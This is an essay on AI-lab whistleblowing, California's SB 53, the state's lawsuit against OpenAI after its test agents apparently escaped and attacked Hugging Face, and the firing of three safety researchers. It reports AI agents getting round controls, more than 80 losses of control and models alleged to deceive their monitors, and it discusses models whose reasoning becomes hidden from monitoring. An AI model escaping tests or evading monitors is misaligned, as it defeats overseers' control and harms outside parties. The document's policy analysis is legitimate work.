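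OpenAI said in the institute's 2026 survey that it still has mutual non-disparagement agreements with some current or former employees, which had been unclear since 2024. In reply to a question about disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, it also claimed to protect them broadly, but its policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. Anthropic has other reporting rules for breaches of law, but has not published them. AIWI said in December 2025 that reports under the published policy went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned Kaplan. Anthropic added more channels in February 2026, including one for informal questions about possible breaches. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes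 an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns.

A channel for reporting breaches is less useful when the rules it enforces are weaker. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened the company's pledge to pause, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic employees can report a breach as safely as before, but fewer of the company's actions would now count as breaches.

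Google DeepMind told the institute that its policy had not changed since the previous survey. Meta was still writing a procedure for reporting AI dangers in mid-2026. It planned to accept anonymous reports and pass them to an internal governance body, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer, who is in charge of the models. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Employees deciding whether to trust Meta are likely to have heard of her, although her book did not report a dangerous model.

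xAI disclosed the least. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), it described its policy as private and limited to xAI employees, and it did not answer the 2026 survey. It has stated that staff can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

The institute gave all nine companies it examined a score of zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. It thinks a good company would survey its staff anonymously and find that at least 70% felt able to raise safety concerns without fear. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' policies. AIWI deals with worried insiders, who may trust their employers less than other staff, so its evidence can't replace such a survey.

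AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took AI safety concerns anonymously to journalists. Distrust of internal channels could explain this, although some of the insiders may have tried those channels first. Three employees whom OpenAI dismissed from its safety teams in October 2026 also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

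OpenAI has a faster route for complaints about anything that slows work. Staff can email an address called "friction", and senior leaders review the messages, as NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?* describes. Altman or the company's president, Greg Brockman, sometimes steps in personally. One former employee praised the system for bypassing layers of management. Safety staff may have equally good access through ordinary meetings, but the formal route for someone who wants to slow a launch starts with Compliance rather than senior leaders.

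### The board and Altman in November 2023

The best-known case of executives taking complaints to an AI company's board happened at OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within five days.

The complaints were mostly about Altman's honesty. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said two executives had shown the board screenshots and other documents. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some directors also felt Altman had told them too little about his start-up investments.

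Whether the board was also trying to slow the company down is disputed. In a letter to Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan attributed the dismissal partly to "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". They also cited reports that GPT-4 was tested in Microsoft's Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and traced it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review was not neutral, since OpenAI commissioned it, but the known complaints fit its account fairly well.

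More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many staff were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. The equity that discouraged employees from criticising OpenAI after they left also gave them a reason to oppose the directors who had acted on a complaint.

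I know of no model that the episode held back. OpenAI did delay its GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, from November to January, but because of the upheaval rather than out of caution. It said unexpected events had kept it busy. Toner and another director who had voted against Altman left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat on it, so anyone thinking of taking a complaint to OpenAI's directors could see that directors who had acted on one were no longer on the board.

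### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing group told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that this was not the best way to work and the group was rethinking its approach.

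The pressure did not delay the launch. The public learned of the complaints two months afterwards, when they could influence only later models.

### Adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then moved the feature to early 2026. Ryan Beiermeister, who led the company's product policy team, opposed it. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had told colleagues she feared that the feature would harm users and that OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI dismissed her in January and says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

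OpenAI did not release adult mode in early 2026 either. In March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. This is better evidence that internal objections can stop a launch than the board episode or GPT-4o's tests.

But there are other explanations. OpenAI was cutting side projects at the time to focus on its main products, investors have more leverage than employees, and the first postponement came before Beiermeister's dismissal. The objections probably helped, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Even if they were decisive, shelving adult mode did little to slow AI development, because the feature would not have changed how capable ChatGPT's underlying models were.

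### Objections to testing and launching models

Objections can delay a product when the objector has authority over it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had repeatedly delayed launches of search and voice products because she thought they weren't ready. That June, OpenAI announced a one-month delay to GPT-4o's new voice mode, partly to make it better at refusing certain content. Amanda Askell's account of joining launch discussions at Anthropic suggests that a trusted colleague without Murati's rank could have a similar influence, but Askell did not name a launch she had delayed.

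Employees without seniority or influence with management fared worse. Kokotajlo said he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend less effort on releasing new models. Sherry reports that Altman seemed to agree, but very little changed.

Two OpenAI employees gave a more specific warning before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), describes emails in which they told top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

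This case is close to a direct test of whether internal reports slow a laboratory. The employees sent specific warnings months in advance to people with the power to act, who put the schedule first. The evidence is better than usual because the reporters saw the messages. It does not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, and a case involving two employees at one company is too little evidence to tell how often such warnings succeed elsewhere.

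Five people told Reuters that other security concerns from staff, about loose access to research documents and poorly checked software, had reached OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI responded that it kept its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

In one of the earliest warnings, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2023 memo that the Chinese government might get hold of the company's technology. He later said that human resources had reprimanded him for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak and denies that his security concerns were the reason.

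In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who ran its production systems onto security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. The company also paused some of its training that summer. The timing suggests that the attack did more than the staff warnings to change OpenAI's priorities. Reassigning so many engineers probably slowed their other projects, so OpenAI may have lost more time by ignoring its staff than it would have by monitoring the tests properly.

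## Reports made to government and the power to stop work

The two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring without result. If they had written to the government instead, probably no American agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could have investigated and asked a judge for an order, as he did after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. His lawsuit of 16 November is the best example so far of what a state can do about dangerous testing.

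### What the Attorney General can do with a report

A covered employee such as Maya, Halden's head of biological weapons testing, can write to the Attorney General or use his office's whistleblower hotline, which covers every industry. Under the Labor Code, the office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the first review. California has no agency that inspects AI models, so a report about one would probably stay with the Attorney General's own lawyers. If Maya used Halden's internal channel, the company would have to update her monthly, but SB 53 doesn't require the state to tell her anything.

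The lawyers' options depend on whether Halden broke the law. If Halden published a false claim about its tests, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, but SB 53 does not provide for a court order to halt a model.

If Halden's conduct was dangerous but lawful, SB 53 gives the Attorney General no clear mandate to intervene, as LawAI pointed out. He may pass Maya's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Any of them could pressure Halden, but a launch planned for next month would probably go ahead.

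He can also sue under two older laws, which cover more conduct. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so a practice may violate it without violating any other statute. The public nuisance law covers things that affect a community or a considerable number of people. Under either law, a judge can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Neither law sets a threshold of 50 deaths, so Maya's report of a lawful danger might still give the Attorney General grounds to sue. The main question in the OpenAI case is whether judges will apply these laws to the testing of AI models, and no court has answered it yet.

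The Attorney General also has influence over OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, is part of its structure. After an investigation lasting a year and a half, Bonta secured concessions on the company's restructuring, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). An insider could help him find out whether OpenAI had kept these commitments. He would not have this influence over a laboratory without a charity in its structure.

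### The Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The office must review these reports. It must also accept reports from the public, but it may choose whether to review them. It cannot fine a company or stop a test, because only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53.

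This route is risky for employees because the office is not on SB 53's list of recipients for reports of lawful dangers. If Maya tells the office that Halden has hidden a critical safety incident, she is reporting a violation to a public authority, and section 1102.5 should protect her. If she tells it about a dangerous model that breaks no law, she probably has no protection, although the same email to the Attorney General would have been protected.

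From 1 January 2027, both offices must produce yearly summaries that combine reports and remove identifying details. The Attorney General's summary will cover the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. Until the first one appears, outsiders have no official count of SB 53 whistleblower reports. The published accounts of the OpenAI case do not mention a whistleblower report, but this is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because the act exempts these reports from the public records law and most whistleblowers have good reason to stay quiet.

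### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

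The main reason is that most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but nobody has reported a death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, and the state now alleges that the company's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Somebody could argue that the agents' ability to break into a company on their own showed this greater risk, although the state evidently did not think so at the time.

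The state could treat the attack as evidence of a different violation. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks. California alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report that cites the court papers. If SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that framework, the alleged failure would have violated the law whether or not anyone had to report the attack. The employees who warned about monitoring would then have been reporting a violation, and section 1102.5 would have protected them whatever their jobs were.

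In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The extension would give employees a new kind of violation to report, but would not give the state power to stop work on a model.

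Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. It would also have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. The Hugging Face attack would have had a much better chance of meeting that test, which did not require anyone to have been hurt.

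### What set off California's case

OpenAI's monitoring did not uncover the attack. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* traces the lawsuit to that disclosure, so in the known history of the case, Hugging Face and OpenAI played a larger role than any whistleblower.

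By September, Bonta had announced a formal investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of wider monitoring of the industry. Bonta said that month that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

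During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. This was more than it had told the public and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta later called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

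The state says OpenAI obstructed it in other respects. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the Attorney General sued without knowing what most of the 80 incidents were.

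Insiders contributed to the case mainly through their earlier public statements. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. A confidential tip may have helped too, but the victim's discovery and OpenAI's own statements are enough to explain why the state investigated.

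### What the state wants from the court

The state filed the suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It accuses them of violating the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely they test models, and of creating a public nuisance through the testing. The complaint's title cites those two laws but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

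Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop violating the law and to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

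If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. SB 53 allows more than twice that for a single violation by a large developer. The total could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI misled. Either way, the injunction is the part that could affect how quickly OpenAI works.

A court order to test safely could act as a training pause. If a judge barred OpenAI from running its most capable agents until an outside expert approved their test environment, and the expert took six weeks, those runs would wait six weeks. A weaker order might only require OpenAI to keep the safeguards it has already added, which would delay nothing. The state could win either order, so a victory would not show that the suit had slowed the company.

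OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models. He pointed to its published technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying such behaviour, and said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

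He is right that other laboratories have had similar problems, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed their own breakouts. That may be a good reason for the state to investigate them, but it is a weak defence for OpenAI. His claim of transparency is harder to judge, because OpenAI has published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack and, according to the state, very little about the other incidents.

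The suit has not visibly delayed anything so far. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, five days before the subpoena, and ended it on 1 October, the day after the subpoena. The subpoena therefore did not cause the pause, and there is no sign that it made the pause longer. A trial could easily be years away, and OpenAI will probably have replaced every model involved by then.

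### What an insider could add now

When Bonta announced the suit, his office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An employee who knows what happened in the other incidents could give the state the information it says the subpoenas failed to produce, and could help its lawyers request specific documents instead of everything.

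The suit may also make it safer to report. Tomas, the engineer who is probably not a covered employee, is protected only if he reasonably believes he is reporting a violation. Before November, an OpenAI engineer in his position who saw agents escape from a test might have struggled to name the law the company had broken. He can now point out that the Attorney General considers this conduct illegal. He could keep his protection even if a court later disagreed, because his belief only had to be reasonable.

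If the court accepts the state's theory, employees at other laboratories would benefit too. Dangerous testing could then count as a violation even where SB 53 does not prohibit it, and section 1102.5 would protect many more reports. If the court rejects the theory, employees will be roughly where they were before the suit.

Other states have asked for more than California has. A coalition of attorneys general called on OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It also asked the company to immediately stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. That would have been a real halt, but OpenAI was free to refuse the request.

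### Federal inquiries

Covered employees may also report to a federal authority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is an obvious candidate because it polices unfair and deceptive business practices, much as California does under its Unfair Competition Law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so something else must have prompted it. A tip from an insider is only one possible cause.

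The FTC can demand documents and ask a court for an injunction, and companies often settle by accepting its orders. In 2021, one such order required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had built with users' photos. But the FTC had accused Everalbum of deceiving users about their data. If Halden is honest about a dangerous model, the FTC would have to argue that building or testing it is unfair to consumers, which is a harder case.

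Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September. It concerned the Hugging Face attack, which was publicly known, so the inquiry could have begun without a whistleblower's report. Congress can summon executives, demand documents and pass laws, but a senator cannot order a company to stop a training run. An inquiry can still encourage caution, because executives who expect to testify may want another safety test on record.

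### Proposals for stop power

The House's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous development, which could include a training run. The Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, and seems aimed more at releases. Under either proposal, an employee could report to an official whose decision could bind the company before anyone had won a lawsuit.

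The wording could matter a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. An agency that could only block releases could have kept that model from the public but not stopped the test.

A draft bill attributed to Anthropic would use 45-day orders. An order that only blocked a release would delay the best available systems by the full 45 days only if the company was at least 45 days ahead of its rivals, since otherwise a rival could release a comparable system sooner. An order that also stopped training would delay the company's later models.

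A short limit on stop-work orders prevents an agency from halting a company's work and then taking a year to decide, but it also leaves the agency little time to gather evidence. California served its subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, saying it still lacked basic information. A 45-day order issued with the subpoena would have expired before the suit. The government would need a way to extend an order when a company withholds evidence. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to withhold it until the order expired.

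### How wide the power should be

Speed is a good argument for giving an agency wide power to stop work. California sued almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure and still has no ruling. An agency with the power to stop work could act while a dangerous test is still running. California also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. A laboratory gets most of the benefit from testing quickly, while others bear much of the damage if its agents escape, so it has too little reason to stop on its own.

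Both sides of this dispute compare AI to cars. Bonta told reporters that companies should not build or test things that can hurt people, "whether it's a car or a toy", without safeguards. The Los Angeles Times describes an older essay in which Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the broad release of AI so that society could learn to live with it. They compared AI safeguards to better roads and seat belts, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving. Their argument applies poorly to secret tests, because people cannot adapt to a model they do not know exists. American regulators can also force carmakers to recall dangerous cars, so the comparison gives some support to a limited power to stop a product.

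The best argument against giving officials wide power to stop work is that they would often be wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 reported dangers are serious, and that an agency correctly stops 90% of the serious ones and mistakenly stops 10% of the others. It would issue 14 orders, and between nine and ten would be mistakes. That might be acceptable if each mistake delayed work by a few weeks and each correct order prevented a disaster. It would be bad policy if most orders lasted a year and the company would have fixed most of the serious dangers anyway. Better evidence from insiders would reduce the mistakes, so the power to stop work and whistleblower protection are more useful together than separately.

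The power to stop work could also make companies less open. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing rogue behaviour and promised to err on the side of transparency, Reuters reports. Two months later California used the company's own disclosures against it. Executives at other laboratories may decide to describe their next incident as vaguely as the law allows, and they would be more tempted to do so if a disclosure could lead to a shutdown. Mandatory reporting with heavy penalties for concealment would help, but the state can punish concealment only if it finds out about it, and an employee may be the only person able to report it.

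A government that has the power may also be reluctant to use it. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, so depending on this money does not prevent enforcement. But asking a court to require safer tests is politically much easier than ordering one of the state's most valuable companies to stop work.

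An agency's power to halt a training run could make employees more or less likely to report. Some stay silent because they think nobody will act, and this power would give them a better reason to report. Others want a fault fixed without shutting down their colleagues' project or reducing the value of everyone's equity. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, most of the staff took his side, and a planned share sale was at risk. An employee who knows that a report could cost hundreds of colleagues a great deal of money may keep quiet even if the law protects their job. More of these employees might report to an agency that could order a smaller remedy, such as two more weeks of tests.

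## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with outside safety organisations. A worried employee can talk to a manager, an official or a reporter, and increasingly to an outside evaluator, a specialist body that AI companies invite in to test their models and examine their failures. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report.

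### The dismissals and the open letter

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its sources said OpenAI had accused three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI did not name the people or the organisation, or say what the information was. The Journal identified the three as Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

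On 8 October the researchers gave their own accounts on X. Each described a different reason for the dismissal, and Korbak said he had received nothing in writing.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so talking to METR was his job |
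| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive |

Korbak thought the stated reason was a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed the company fired him for these warnings.

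The three also published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of a press leak about OpenAI's models and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They did not ask for their jobs back. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its researchers keep talking to outside experts, and set clear rules for such contact.

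OpenAI replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express reproduces. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what it was. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers about monitoring and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

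Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an internal investigation, and that contact with outsiders was part of the case against at least some of them. They dispute whether any confidential information left the company and whether the researchers' safety advocacy influenced the decision.

### The leak investigation

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a longer Wall Street Journal report from later that month, explains much of what OpenAI had left out. The dispute began over how to build models. Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have worked through problems by writing out steps in an internal chain of thought. People who read it can sometimes catch a model planning something it should not do, and OpenAI's staff used these records to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni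 and Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve this kind of monitoring, and Wang was a co-author.

In summer 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. The three researchers feared that these designs could speed up progress while making the models harder to control. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

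If the researchers were right about the designs, their proposal would have slowed development, because companies would have given up a faster route to better models. The proposal went further than a release delay, and it depended on rivals accepting the same limit.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set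 those chats to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. OpenAI has published no evidence that any of them leaked anything. Korbak describes disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

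Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since a single investigation could have found a different problem with each person. Wang's case is harder for OpenAI to explain. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the public with no specific account of what Wang did wrong.

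OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to be vague, such as protecting the secret it thought somebody had leaked. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal may also have made it cautious. The alleged leak in his case was a document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. According to the blog post *openai 8 the right to warn*, he said the company told him that his security memo to the board was the reason he was fired rather than warned. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that giving this reason made OpenAI look worse. Employers often say less after such episodes, whether or not they have something to hide.

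### How SB 53 applies

To win under SB 53, a researcher would have to show that they were a covered employee, that they reported a qualifying danger or violation to a permitted recipient, and that the report contributed to their dismissal.

Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees. Keeping models' reasoning readable addresses the risk of a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, which is one kind of critical safety incident. Luskin omits this kind from her summary of the definition, so readers who rely on it might conclude that only staff who deal with deaths, injuries or damage are covered. Wang's status is less certain. According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, one of the three was a research programme manager for alignment, and a court might ask whether someone in that job was responsible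 for the risk or only organised the people who were.

The biggest obstacle to any whistleblower claim based on conversations with METR is that METR is a private nonprofit whose staff were not OpenAI employees. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI let METR, along with a Redwood employee on contract to METR, work from its offices for six days. That access did not make METR a government agency. Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job makes the dismissal look unfair, but it does not make the conversations protected disclosures.

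The researchers' denials also make this kind of claim awkward. Someone who says they told METR nothing confidential would struggle to argue that the law protected them for telling METR about a danger.

The researchers would have a stronger case if they relied on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak objected internally that METR would not get enough access. Whistleblower protections can cover disclosures to superiors, so the researchers could argue that OpenAI punished them for these conversations and used the leak investigation as an excuse.

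They would then have to show that what they said inside the company was the kind of report SB 53 protects. If Balesni's proposal said only that companies should agree not to build models with hidden reasoning, a judge could see it as an opinion about industry policy, because it does not identify a specific and substantial danger that OpenAI was creating. His public statement that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone has the same weakness, since it concerns AI in general. If he instead showed executives tests in which Astra misbehaved and the monitors missed it, that would be much closer to the danger SB 53 describes, because a model that evades its developer's control can be a source of catastrophic risk.

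A report of a violation, such as the monitoring failures that California alleges, might be easier to prove, and the researchers would not need to be covered employees. Nothing they have published shows that they described their concerns as violations.

Wang could also argue that she is protected for signing a July letter in which she and more than a thousand other staff at AI companies asked for slower development. She has described the letter as a petition to the US government. A federal authority is a permitted recipient, but the letter was mainly a policy request and probably did not disclose information about a particular danger at OpenAI.

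If one of the researchers proved that he had made a protected report, the timing of his dismissal would help his case. Balesni circulated his proposal in August and lost his job within about two months. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. It could point to the Signal messages, and to any colleagues who helped write the proposal and still work at OpenAI. It would also have to explain the undisclosed breach of trust, at least to the judge.

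### Where lawyers differ

Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought the law probably should not protect them, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three researchers, because nobody outside knew at the time what they had shared or with whom.

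Other lawyers have given different answers on whether the law protects employees who warn of dangers that break no law. In June 2024, before SB 53, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn argued that about 45 states, including California, have a public policy exception that should protect an AI employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe. TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* also reports the view of Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, who thought such an employee would have little federal protection unless the concern fitted an existing statute, such as one on securities fraud. The two views are compatible because Kohn relied on state law and Rapp discussed federal law. Kohn was also talking about taking a concern to the authorities, so his argument does not clearly help someone who took it to METR.

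There is a reasonable case for protecting reports to evaluators. METR's staff can read an agent's logs and judge whether an employee's fear is justified, which a lawyer in the Attorney General's office probably cannot. The Right to Warn letter proposed such a route in 2024. But a private body has no public duty to keep secrets, and a company cannot easily share sensitive material with evaluators if every employee may legally send them more. A law could limit the risk by protecting only reports to named evaluators that have accepted confidentiality rules.

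It would also need to protect the evaluators. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a company's confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from reporting a catastrophic risk to a regulator, or even to the company's own board. If an employee confided in METR, METR might be unable to act on the information.

### Demands since the dismissals

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI or filed an official complaint. A confidential report to the Attorney General or a private arbitration would leave little public trace, so they may not have dropped the matter.

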